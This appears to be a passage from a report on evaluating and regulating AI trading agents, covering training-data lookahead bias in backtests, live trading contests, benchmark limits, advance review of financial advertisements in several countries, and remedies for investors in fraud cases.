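### A model that remembers the test period

A backtest runs a strategy on past data while withholding the data that came later. That works for a fixed rule such as "buy when the price passes its 50-day average", because the rule contains no information about what happened in 2022. But a language model may have been trained on thousands of articles about 2022, and the testing software cannot remove what the model learned from them. The important date is therefore the model's training cutoff, when its training text ends.

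In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much three AI models remembered by asking them 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. Average scores ranged from 85% on questions about prices to 93% on questions about how shares had reacted to events.

They also tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They chose two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in mid-2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. Every agent's total return was lower in the second period, by amounts ranging from 50% for TradingAgents to 72% for FinMem.

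Two periods with the same market return may not be equally easy to trade, so memory may not explain the whole fall. In another experiment, the researchers altered the agents' data, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. Even so, 82% of FinMem's predictions and 69% of TradingAgents' stayed the same. These agents clearly did not rely much on the data, but some may just have tended to predict rises.

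Other studies suggest that the size of the problem varies widely. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a fixed date with models also trained on later text. A portfolio based on one model's reading of the news earned 29.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) without the later text and 32.7 with it, about a tenth more. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) reports a much larger effect, with one model's average backtest return falling by 67% when its memories of past outcomes were weakened.

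A model can also have memorized a period without using that information to trade. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, only company names and 20-day periods in 2022. It predicted the direction of the share price correctly 75% of the time, against 53% for always choosing the more common direction. But when the model forecast from market data, including the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. Pelloway cannot tell in advance whether its rented model will trade on what it has memorized, so a good backtest on data from before the training cutoff is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

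*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that all the remedies for lookahead bias have drawbacks. Hiding company names leaves subtler clues, and training a new model on dated text is expensive. Testing a model only on dates after its training cutoff removes the bias. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the paper's measure of bias fell to about zero in the year after the cutoff. But a recent model has few such dates to test on.

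Upgrades make this worse. Suppose Pelloway's model has a cutoff at the end of January 2026, and the company collects ten months of clean results. It then switches to a model whose training text runs to the end of October. Nine of those ten months are not a clean test of the new model. It can take years of live trading to show that even a good strategy works, and few companies will keep the same model that long. Pelloway could instead test its whole method live, including upgrades, much as investors judge a fund whose managers change. It would then have to disclose that the record comes from several models in succession.

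The software around the model can also give it information from the future. A headline published at 16:05 has the same date as that day's 16:00 closing price, so a backtest that matches news to prices by date lets the agent trade on news that did not exist yet. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet on a fall after bad news. On 2026 data, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines by date, but it lost 0.07% a trade when Wang matched them by the minute and traded at the next opening price.

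An examiner can look for such leaks by choosing a day in a recorded test, replacing the prices and headlines after it with random ones, and replaying the test. If this changes anything the model saw up to that day, future data has leaked into the test. Wang planted 48 leaks to test this check. It caught all 48 when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions, but missed 12 when the days were set at fixed points in the period.

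### Longer backtests and live contests

The first papers on trading agents reported impressive returns from small tests. TradingAgents was tested on three shares over three months, and FinMem on five over six months. In their FINSABER tests, Li and colleagues ran FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on many more shares over two decades, including shares in companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly selected shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem slightly less than zero. Nearly all of this period came before the models' training cutoffs, so any effect of memory should have helped the agents.

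*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoided the memory problem by testing models on trading from March to June 2025, after their training cutoffs. Each model traded 20 large US shares with $100,000 of simulated money, and the published figures are averages of three runs. Splitting the money equally across the shares and holding them throughout returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat that return, although the abstract says most models struggled to do so. None beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the test left out trading costs. In a separate comparison, every model did worse than the equal split while the market fell in early 2025 and better while it rose that summer.

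Live contests avoid the memory problem because models cannot have memorized outcomes that have not happened yet. The research firm Nof1 started the best-known one, Alpha Arena, on 18 October 2025. Nof1 argues in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that fixed tests soon end up in training data and stop being informative. According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, six models each received $10,000 to trade without human help. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen had gained 22.3% and DeepSeek had made a profit, while the four US models had lost money. GPT-5 lost the most. Jiemian puts its loss at more than 62%, but the final balance of $4,126 reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies about 59%.

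A seller whose bot runs on Qwen could truthfully advertise the 22.3%, but one account can do well by luck. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a much larger trial of a related model, Qwen3-235B, in which 3,505 customer accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The accounts showed no skill at predicting the direction of prices. A second group of agents, mostly trading simulated money that summer, lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders. Kimi K2.5 clearly won a six-week live test of other 2026 models, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, but trading more often did not reliably help.

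Stronger models have not yet given sellers many more good results to cite. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian and colleagues tested 38 combinations of model and effort level. Each model could try up to five programs on data from 2022 and 2023 before submitting one for 2024. The Chinese market, with every stock weighted equally, gained 17.1% that year. Only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat it, returning 18.4%, though its portfolio fell 35.9% from its peak during the year. The same model trailed the market by 8 to 20 percentage points at its other four effort levels, and one narrow win among 38 combinations could easily be luck.

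The training data for models released in 2026 probably also covers 2024. The best program written by GPT-6 Astra held cash through a sharp fall early that year. Qian and colleagues credit a rule that the model added in response to its losses in 2022 and 2023. They may be right, but training data about 2024 could have led the model to add the same rule.

Kepler-1, a strategy that gained 93%, ranks first in *Quant-Arena*. Its owner, Einsia AI, also created the benchmark. A company that chooses the market, the year and the trading rules can favour its own product in many ways, even unintentionally, so the result would be more credible if an outsider had run the test.

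### Skill, risk and the choice of comparison

An agent can beat an index without choosing good shares. If it keeps half its money in cash, it will lose only about half as much as the market in a bad year. Analysts separate this effect from skill with a regression:

agent's return − cash return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The market term is the market's return above cash. The next three terms measure how well small companies, growth companies and recent winners did compared with other shares. Each b shows how strongly the agent's return moved with its factor, and b₁ is usually called beta. Alpha (α) is the average return that these exposures do not explain, so a reliably positive alpha is much better evidence of skill than a high return.

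Wang ran six models from four companies through 91 backtests, covering the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but that alone is weak evidence, because a single run could only have detected an alpha of at least about 14% a year. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Each of the six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 in 2022, but only because it held fewer shares.

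Whether an AI model appears to invest well can depend on the benchmark. In Wang's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% for 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500. But an equal split across the 56 companies it could choose from would have returned 40.1%, and a simple rule that follows price trends returned 67.4%. The S&P 500 was too low a benchmark because the list consisted of today's largest companies, which had done well since 2020.

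In an old advertisement, Pelloway claimed to read 40,000 news stories a day. To test whether news helped, Wang removed the headlines from two models' data. Their returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to 2.7). Giving the models headlines about the wrong company made no measurable difference either.

Wang tested mid-size models that had general instructions and public data and made one set of decisions a week. A stronger model with better data might do better, so Wang's results do not prove Pelloway's claim false. But Wang's agents were much better at following rules than at picking shares. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in risky markets, the proportion of its money in shares fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Pelloway would therefore find it far easier to support a claim that its product "carries out your trading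 rules" than a claim that it "beats the market".

### What a benchmark score can support

Pelloway might prefer to advertise that its agent uses "the world's top-ranked AI". That could be true on one test, but customers would still learn little about the product from it.

A benchmark that counts only correct answers can give the same score to two very different models. Suppose each model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about companies' debts. On the other 20, one responds "I don't know", while the other gives false figures. An agent running on the second model might buy shares based on those figures.

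Trading benchmarks are closer to Pelloway's claim, but their results depend heavily on the test conditions. In *StockBench*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked last when the market fell and first when it rose. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of stocks available to trade, and Kimi K2 lost 4.6% on average with five stocks and gained 3.2% with ten. Some of that difference may come from the stocks rather than the model, but a seller could truthfully quote either figure.

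A score can also measure a skill that does not produce profits. Qian and colleagues checked how closely each program's ranking of shares matched their later returns. GLM-5.3 at its highest effort had a correlation of 0.046 and lost 7.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort had a correlation of −0.002 and gained 4.4%. The correlation covers every share, but each portfolio held only about 75 top-ranked shares. For most of the models, those shares earned less than those ranked slightly lower.

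A good trading score in one market may not carry over to another. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares in *LiveTradeBench*, at 6.3%, but lost 33.7% on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Yu and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 models lost money there.

### A verification file

A firm can keep all the evidence for one claim in a single file. The table shows what Pelloway's file could contain if Pelloway were an SEC-registered adviser, and whether existing rules require each item. No rule or order expressly requires the items marked "Inference", but the evidence above suggests a careful firm would keep them.

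| Item | What Pelloway would record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Returned more than the S&P 500, with dividends and after all fees, in 2027", and every place it appeared | Required: advisers must keep their advertisements and be able to support factual claims |
| Model version | Supplier, model, effort setting, and Pelloway's own instructions and code | Inference, though advisers must keep the records behind advertised returns |
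| Training cutoff | The date the supplier states, and the date it released the model | Inference from the duty to explain the limitations of a backtest |
| Test fixed in advance | Dates, permitted investments and measure of success, written down before the first trade | Inference |
| Comparison | An index fund, an equal split across the same shares, a simple trend rule, and the agent's average cash holding | Inference |
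| Costs | Subscriptions, commissions, gaps between buying and selling prices, and charges for the model | Required in part: returns before fees need returns after fees beside them |
| All runs | Every account and every test, including abandoned ones | Required in part: advisers may not select results or periods unfairly |
| Human interventions | Each order that a person placed, changed or blocked | Inference, supported by the SEC's order against Presto |
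| Failures | Outages, misread figures, invented facts and rejected orders | Required in part: an advertisement that promotes benefits must treat material risks fairly |
| Independent tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could withhold the results | Inference |
| Date for retesting | After any change of model or instructions, and at least once a year | The FTC's order requires timely evidence from Workado; inference for others |

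Sellers who are not registered advisers have fewer specific duties. The FTC's reasonable-basis rule applies to most of them, as it did to DoNotPay, but it does not require them to keep a specific set of records.

Fixing the test in advance is probably the most useful inferred item, because it stops Pelloway from choosing its best months afterwards. Recording every run is nearly as useful. In Wang's tests, two runs of one model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If Pelloway ran the agent ten times and kept only the best result, it could easily make an average agent look like a strong one.

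A paid tester can still be independent. Preventing the seller from hiding bad results matters more than whether the tester is paid. *Quant-Arena* does this well, despite its owner's interest, by publishing results automatically and not letting participants withdraw them.

### Costs for small firms and trade secrets

Model calls would probably be a small part of the cost. Each of Wang's backtests needed about 48 calls, so nine would need about 435. Even at an assumed 50 cents a call, those would cost less than $220. Staff time and licensed news data would cost far more, and spending more would not shorten a year of live trading.

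A strict standard could leave performance advertising to established firms, even when a newcomer has the better product. This is a fair objection to requiring the whole file for every claim, but a weaker one to requiring it for "beats the market", which is expensive to prove mainly because it is so broad. If Pelloway claimed only that its agent carries out customers' rules, it would need a few hundred test orders, a list of failures and a new test after each upgrade. A small firm could do that in a few weeks.

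Trade secrets are a more serious concern for a firm that rents its model. Competitors can rent the same one, so Pelloway's instructions and data may be all that distinguishes it from them. But a regulator can read the file without publishing it, and federal law lets agencies withhold trade secrets when the public requests documents. Customers only need the claim, the dates, the comparison and the results.

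Pelloway can also show that it fixed its test in advance, without revealing how the agent works, by publishing a hash of the plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later edit to the file changes the code. Wang uses hashes this way to tie each result to the exact data behind it.

The supplier's secrecy is harder to deal with because Pelloway cannot inspect the training data and has to trust the stated cutoff. It can avoid this problem by testing the model only on events that happen after its release, which cannot be in its training data. This works only if the supplier does not update the model under the same name, so Pelloway should ask for a fixed version and record any change.

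### Forecasts of what the AI will do

Pelloway could avoid claims about the present and instead advertise that its agent "will beat the market by 2028". Like the promise of $3,000 a month, this forecast implies that Pelloway has some basis for it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If Pelloway's own tests show the agent trailing an index fund, publishing the forecast without those results would be risky.

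The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a federal law, protects many forecasts by listed companies when investors sue. The protection applies if the company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. It does not apply to a company's first public sale of shares or to cases brought by the SEC. It would not help Pelloway with an advertisement to customers. If Pelloway were a registered adviser, a projected return would also count as hypothetical performance under the Marketing Rule.

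Many forecasts contain a claim about the present. "Our agent learns from every trade and will soon beat the market" is partly a forecast, but it also claims that the agent already learns from its trades, which is either true or false now. Regulators penalized Delphia for describing a planned capability as one it already had.

A more capable model will not necessarily make a trading bot more profitable, even though AI is progressing rapidly and a seller could honestly expect next year's model to be much better. *LiveTradeBench* found almost no relation between models' general ability and their returns on shares, and competitors will be able to rent the better model too. A seller who forecasts higher profits therefore needs a basis for the forecast beyond the supplier's plans for its next model.

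Companies also have to consider what they tell their own investors. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief said in 2026 that its lawyers were looking for at least two kinds of AI fraud: people using AI to deceive others on social media, and companies failing to disclose their use of AI properly. The second could cover omissions as well as boasts. If a listed company sold Pelloway's agent as "our AI" and the business depended on one rented model, investors would probably want to know that the supplier could change or withdraw it.

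## Review before an advertisement is published

A verification file like Pelloway's protects customers only if somebody reads it before the advertisement appears. In most of the cases so far, regulators asked for evidence after customers had paid. Some systems require an earlier check, but what they examine varies widely.

| System | Who checks in advance | What they examine | Do they test the technology? | Main gaps |
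|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers (FINRA) | A supervisor at the firm, and FINRA staff for some material | The advertisement and the firm's support for it | No | Interactive posts; sellers outside FINRA |
| US futures and currency firms (NFA) | A supervisor at the firm, and NFA staff for some audio and video | Wording and performance figures | No | Most written advertisements never reach NFA staff; non-members |
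| United Kingdom | An authorised firm | The promotion and the evidence behind it | Not as a rule | Authorised firms can clear their own promotions |
| India: registering algorithms | The broker and the stock exchange | The algorithm and its provider | Yes, but not for profitability | The advertisement |
| India: verifying returns | A credit rating agency, with a stock exchange | Advice or trades, compared with market data | No | Whether AI produced the advice; firms that do not enrol |

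### Brokers and futures firms in the United States

At a US brokerage, a registered principal (a supervisor with the relevant qualification) must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a retail communication as written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The principal must judge whether the material is fair and balanced, and whether it exaggerates or promises results. The rule does not require the principal to run the advertised software or trace a trade.

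FINRA staff see only some advertisements. During their first year, new members must file widely distributed advertisements at least 10 business days before use. Established firms file a few types in advance and some others within 10 business days after first use.

FINRA (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, staff found that 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before use broke its standards, compared with 10% of the 172,898 filed afterwards. Firms in their first year made 1,295 of the advance filings, and 69% of those broke the standards. Without those firms, the rate for advance filings drops to about 6%.

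A failure can be a missing disclosure rather than a lie. But a principal should have approved every one of these communications before FINRA saw it, so approval inside a new firm is evidently a weak check. FINRA's review was also slow, but the average wait for a communication filed in advance fell from 40 business days in 2023 to 17 in 2025.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications a principal must approve before use. It argued that the present rule is hard to apply to social media and to the volume of material that AI can generate. Firms would remain responsible for everything they publish, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The proposal would also start a new member's year of advance filing when it first files rather than when it joins. About 60% of first-year filers had waited at least 91 business days before filing anything,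 which used up much of the year.

The NFA applies similar rules to futures and currency firms. In a letter to the CFTC, NFA (2019) set out a rule requiring advertised performance to be net of all commissions, fees and expenses. Firms that use a testimonial must state prominently that it does not indicate future success, and must disclose if it was paid for. The law firm Katten describes a free, voluntary programme in which NFA staff review members' promotional material before it is distributed.

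According to the National Law Review, NFA members must submit audio and video promotions for the NFA's approval if they recommend specific trades or discuss past or future profits. If Pelloway were a member, a video advertising its 212% return would need that approval, but the same claim in writing on its website would generally need only a supervisor's review within the firm.

According to a legal note on Mondaq, the NFA may also hold currency dealers responsible for promotional material about third-party trading systems. This gives dealers a reason to check a trading bot seller's claims before referring customers to it, even if the seller never joined the NFA.

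### Approval in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom restricts who may advertise investments. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that promotes an investment to the public must generally be authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, or have an authorised firm approve the promotion. Promoting an investment without meeting this requirement is a crime. If the law covered Pelloway's product, Pelloway would need an authorised firm's approval before publishing any advertisement for it.

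Until 2024, almost any authorised firm could approve promotions for unauthorised businesses, even if it knew little about the product. Since 7 February 2024, a firm has needed specific permission from the FCA to do this. It does not need that permission to approve promotions for its own corporate group, or for its appointed representatives in the business it takes responsibility for. The FCA assesses whether an applicant has the expertise to judge the promotions it wants to approve, so a firm that knows nothing about AI should not be approving promotions for AI products.

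The promotion must be "fair, clear and not misleading". An approver should ask Pelloway for the evidence behind its 87% accuracy claim. But Pelloway chooses the approver and pays its fee, so an approver that asks difficult questions may lose Pelloway's business to another approver.

After the FCA intervened, authorised firms withdrew or amended 8,582 promotions in 2022, 10,008 in 2023 and 19,766 in 2024. The rise may reflect worse advertising or closer checking by the FCA, because the totals do not show how many promotions it examined or separate claims about AI from other problems. The totals do suggest that approval misses many problems, because authorised firms had approved these promotions themselves or were responsible for them.

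### Registering trading algorithms in India

India is unusual in checking the algorithm as well as the advertisement. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. The framework covers retail customers who send automated orders through a broker's API, which lets outside software place trades.

The broker is responsible for securing the connection and handling customers' complaints. The stock exchange sets the criteria for admitting algorithm providers and supervises the testing of their products. When SEBI published a draft, the brokerage Zerodha explained that brokers would need an exchange's approval for every algorithm before using it, and that each approved algorithm would get a unique ID. An investigator could then match an order to the registered product behind it, which would answer one of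 the hardest questions in the earlier cases.

SEBI treats algorithms differently depending on whether users can see how they work. A "white box" algorithm has rules that the user can read and reproduce, such as buying a share when its price passes its 50-day average. The provider of a "black box" algorithm, whose logic users can't see, must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

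Pelloway's neural network would almost certainly be a black box even if Pelloway published all its code, because a customer could not work out the next trade from millions of numbers. The duty to register again makes sense for products that change, but it is awkward to apply to AI models. Replacing one rented language model with another should surely count as a change of logic, but if a provider retrains its model every night, registering each version would be impractical.

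Exchange approval is also weak evidence that a product makes money. An exchange mainly needs to know that an algorithm will not flood the market with faulty orders, and a bot can pass that test while steadily losing its customers' savings. An unregistered bot would fail even if its strategy were better. In *SEBI’s New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading*, the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva welcomes the added protection but warns of higher costs for brokers and technology firms.

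SEBI first planned to start the framework on 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October after brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time. On 30 September SEBI (2025) postponed it again, and the framework took effect in stages, the last on 1 April 2026.

### How India verifies a return

A separate SEBI scheme covers advertised returns. Investment advisers and research analysts in India previously could not mention past performance in advertisements, and brokers could not mention an algorithm's past or expected returns. SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025) relaxed both bans for figures that an approved agency has verified.

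The agency must be a credit rating agency that has existed for at least 15 years, and it works with a stock exchange that processes the data. SEBI chose CARE Ratings as the agency and the National Stock Exchange as its data centre. According to SEBI (2026), the pilot began on 8 December 2025 and regular service on 4 May 2026.

Suppose Pelloway, a registered research analyst, tells its clients to buy a share at 500 rupees. It must send the recommendation to the data centre at the same time as it tells clients, or at the end of the day for some types of advice. Pelloway later tells clients to sell at 550. The data centre compares the recommendations with records from exchanges, clearing houses and depositories, calculates the return using the agency's published method, and sends the result to the agency, which displays it on its website. The data centre and the agency both keep their records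 for at least five years.

In this example, the recommendation gained 10% before costs, but a client who read the message late and bought at 505 gained 8.9%. SEBI therefore requires a disclaimer that a client's actual return may differ from the verified one, and it prohibits claims about what a particular client earned.

The rules on advertising the result address several tricks from the earlier sections. Suppose the agency has verified three Pelloway algorithms, which returned 40%, 3% and −25%. Pelloway may not advertise the 40% alone. It must state that the agency verified three algorithms and give the range of their returns and other risk figures. It may not pick convenient dates, and it must include a link or QR code to its full record. If it advertises results for single shares, it may not name the shares.

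Sending advice to a third party straight away is the most valuable part of the scheme. It stops sellers from inventing predictions afterwards and replaces backtests with a record of advice given in advance. It also helps against sellers who send opposite tips to two halves of a mailing list, but only if they submit both. However, the data centre has no access to WhatsApp groups, and SEBI acknowledges in its disclaimers that verification relies on data the firms submit.

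The agency does not check where the advice came from. It could correctly verify the return even if a person in Pelloway's office picked every share and Pelloway advertised the return as the work of AI. To check the AI claim, an Indian regulator would still have to trace recommendations back to the software, as an SEC examiner would.

### The scheme's first months

SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026) allowed advisers and analysts who enrolled by 3 August 2026 to keep showing clients certified results from before the scheme until 3 May 2028. After that date they may show only verified figures. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved the enrolment deadline to 3 September after the industry and the agency asked for more time.

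By October, over 250 research analysts and about 110 investment advisers had joined, roughly a tenth of each profession, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026). Only four of the large brokers that SEBI classes as "qualified" had enrolled: Groww, HDFC Securities, Angel One and SMC Global. No algorithm providers had joined, so the scheme had not yet verified the returns of the products most like Pelloway's.

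Cost is one explanation. A qualified broker that offers advice or research can pay either 10 million rupees a year (roughly $100,000) or a usage-based charge. An ordinary broker pays 4 million rupees a year, or less if it has few clients. One industry participant told Business Standard that everything about the platform was great "except its cost". But Pankaj Prasade, who runs the scheme at CARE Ratings, described enrolment as "robust".

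Timing may also explain the slow start. Advisers and analysts must send their advice through the platform for a 90-day "cooling-off" period, and sources said commercial reporting began only in September. It is too early to say whether the scheme has reduced false claims. Its records are also too short to separate skill from luck.

SEBI has been moving away from prior approval of individual advertisements. Brokers have needed approval from an exchange, and advisers and analysts have needed it from a supervisory body. Mutual funds have generally reported their advertisements after publication. In June 2026, SEBI (2026) proposed replacing most prior approval with a requirement to report each advertisement within 24 hours. It reasoned that firms now publish dozens of posts a day, that delay can make a topical advertisement useless, and that approval costs burden small firms most.

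SEBI notified the final advertising code on 8 October 2026. According to Business Standard's *Sebi notifies common ad code, allows celebrity endorsements for brands* (2026), an advertisement featuring a celebrity needs prior approval and may promote a firm's brand but not make claims about a specific product. Firms may advertise a rating or ranking only if a recognised verification agency produced it from a study of all relevant firms in the category. Meeting this condition will be difficult while nine in ten advisers remain outside the scheme.

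### AI washing in Europe, Canada and Australia

Regulators elsewhere have mostly told supervised firms that existing rules apply to claims about AI. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms to be open about the role of AI in their decisions and to describe their use of it in a clear, fair and not misleading way. The Canadian Securities Administrators, which represent the provincial regulators, warned about AI washing by name in December 2024. They expect companies to have a reasonable basis for what they say about AI, and they expect funds that promote their use of AI not to mislead investors about it.

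The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) examined 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms for an October 2024 report. It reminded firms that any claims about their AI and its performance must be factual and accurate. The review covered how firms govern AI, so it did not establish how many advertised it falsely.

None of these three documents announced an enforcement case over AI washing, and none required firms to submit AI claims before publishing them. The SEC brought the best-known AI-washing case against a Canadian firm, Delphia. Australia's greenwashing cases show how a court could treat a false claim about an investment process. In September 2024 the Federal Court ordered Vanguard's Australian business to pay A$12.9 million for misleading investors about the ethical screening of a bond fund. ASIC could make a similar argument against a fund that said AI screened its investments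 when it screened only some of them.

### Whether to check more advertisements in advance

Advance review works best on claims that fail as soon as somebody asks for evidence. An outside reviewer could have discovered with one question that Global Predictions could not support its claim to be the first regulated AI adviser. Delphia's false claims would have been harder to catch. Its own reviewers approved them for years, and an outsider who read only the advertisement and a manager's explanation might well have done the same. To be useful against AI washing, a review has to include evidence from the system itself, such as ten orders traced back to the model.

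A review can also make a poor product look better than it is. Suppose 360 advisers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 45 will beat it three years in a row. Each of those 45 could then advertise an accurate, verified record with the agency's name beside it. India's ban on selective display does not solve this problem, because it requires an adviser to disclose its own failures but not those of the other 315. The agency could help by publishing, next to each adviser's record, the results of everyone who enrolled, including those who later left.

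The agency also collects its fees from the firms it verifies. SEBI requires an oversight committee on which independent members outnumber representatives of the agency and the exchange, but it counts as independent the representatives of advisers and brokers, whose businesses pay the fees. A published method and regular audits would probably offer better protection than the committee, since the agency's work is mostly arithmetic that others can repeat.

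Delay and cost are good reasons not to review everything. Waiting 17 business days is tolerable for an advertisement about a yearly return, but not for a comment on this morning's prices. A large broker can spread a fixed fee over millions of customers, whereas a newcomer with a better product may be unable to afford to advertise its results. Based on FINRA's figures, a reasonable compromise would be to review advertisements from new firms and those with numerical performance claims in advance, and check samples of everything else after publication. India's fees should also be lower for firms with less revenue, as they partly are already.

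None of this stops a seller who ignores the law. The organisers of Morocoin would not have sent their WhatsApp messages to a principal for review, and fraudsters who file false forms with the SEC could also forge a verification certificate. Strict rules for licensed firms may even help such sellers, because honest firms then have to advertise modest, heavily qualified returns alongside fraudulent claims of 98% accuracy.

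Companies that carry the advertisements can close part of this gap, because they can refuse a seller without finding out who or where it is. Since September 2021 Google has required most businesses that advertise financial services to people in the United Kingdom to show that the FCA has authorised them. Google only has to look up the firm and confirm that the advertiser is that firm, without judging the AI. The check does not cover private chat groups, where members of the fake investment clubs received most of their tips.

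## Choosing cases, stopping schemes and returning money

Regulators usually sue after the money has moved. The SEC sued Cryptoaiml 18 months after the period in which the platform allegedly took deposits. By then, how much a court can achieve depends on who the seller is and where the money went.

### Remedies in the order agencies use them

In an urgent case, the agency goes to a federal judge before the seller knows about the investigation. If the agency shows that the seller is likely to hide the money, the judge can freeze the seller's assets and issue a temporary restraining order, which typically requires the seller to stop for up to 14 days. The judge then holds a hearing on whether these restrictions should last until the case ends. The other remedies usually come later, in a judgment or settlement, although prosecutors can open a criminal case at any time.

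| Remedy | What it does | Against a registered adviser | Against an anonymous platform abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Stops sales at once | Rarely necessary unless clients' money is disappearing | Helps only while people are still depositing |
| Asset freeze | Stops the seller, banks and exchanges from moving money | As above | The most valuable remedy, if it comes within days |
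| Receiver | Puts an outsider in charge of the business | Suits a firm that has misused clients' money | Usually leaves the receiver with nothing to run |
| Injunction | Makes further violations contempt of court | Works well | Easy to ignore |
| Disgorgement | Takes away the profits | Works if the firm can pay | Works only on money that somebody has frozen |
| Penalty | Punishes the violation | Works if the firm can pay | Seldom collectable |
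| Industry ban | Bars a person or firm from regulated work | Can end a career | No threat to an executive who does not exist |
| Criminal referral | Asks prosecutors to consider charges | Suits deliberate fraud | Needs a name and usually a foreign arrest |

A freeze works because it binds companies that the thief does not control. Banks and US crypto exchanges must block the account, and stablecoin issuers can often disable particular coins. Nobody can disable bitcoin in an unhosted wallet, which is one reason fraudsters like these wallets. The most useful freeze in the cases so far came from FXChoice, the broker that blocked Mirror Trading International's account in 2020 without waiting for a court order.

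If investigators can find the crypto but not the thief, prosecutors can sue the property itself, a procedure called civil forfeiture. In June 2025 the Justice Department filed such a case over about $225 million in crypto that it had traced to investment scams. Forfeiture is probably a better tool against platforms like Morocoin than an unpaid penalty, because prosecutors don't have to identify the owner.

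Disgorgement takes away the seller's profits, whereas restitution repays what the victims lost. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement in SEC cases to the seller's net profits and said it should generally go to victims. Penalties normally go to the US Treasury, but the SEC can put them into a fund for investors.

### What Rimar's investors can recover

The SEC did create such a fund for Rimar's investors. It knew where to find Itai Liptz and Clifford Boro, and both agreed to pay, so investors were more likely to recover money than in most of these cases.

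The two men paid $310,000 in penalties, all of which went into the fund. The SEC also ordered Liptz to give up $213,611, covering his personal expenses and interest, but this added no money to the fund. The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026) explains that the agency treated this sum as already paid because the companies had offset it in July 2024 against money Liptz had put into them earlier.

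The fund equals 8.3% of the $3.725 million that Rimar raised, or about $6,900 for each of the 45 investors, who had put in about $83,000 on average. The average payment could be smaller because taxes, fees and expenses come out of the fund, though it also earns interest. The SEC's *Notice of Proposed Plan of Distribution and Opportunity for Comment* (2026) bases each payment on the investor's losses on the SAFEs, so the plan does not cover losses on Rimar's advisory service.

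It also took a long time. Five months after the settlement, the SEC's *Extension Order* (2025) gave staff another year to appoint an administrator, work out a method and draft a plan. Staff published the proposed plan on 10 March 2026, three days before the deadline, and nobody commented. The SEC approved it on 30 April, more than 18 months after the settlement. Some of this procedure seems excessive for 45 people on a list, though it makes sense for a fund with thousands of unknown claimants.

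Titan, by contrast, could afford to repay its customers almost in full.

### What Mirror Trading International's members can recover

The sums ordered in the Mirror Trading International (MTI) cases are thousands of times larger. Besides Steynberg's penalty, a Texas court ordered him and MTI each to pay about $1.7 billion in restitution. Both orders concern the same bitcoin, so adding them would count it twice. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023) warns that such orders "may not result in the recovery of any money lost". Brazilian media reported in 2024 that Steynberg had died of a heart attack, though some believe he faked his death.

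The main recovery came from the account that FXChoice had frozen. MTI's South African liquidators, who collect a failed company's assets for its creditors, received the 1,280 bitcoin in 2021 and sold it for about 1.1 billion rand. The recovered bitcoin was 4.4% of the 29,421 bitcoin in the CFTC's case. The Citizen's *The evaporating MTI pot of funds* describes what happened next.

| Money in the MTI estate | Amount |
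|---|---|
| Sale of 1,280 bitcoin in 2021 | About R1.1 billion |
| Liquidators' fees, in their June 2023 account | R120.4 million |
| Tax settlement | R283 million |
| Balance in December 2024 | About R550 million |
| Payments to creditors by then | None |

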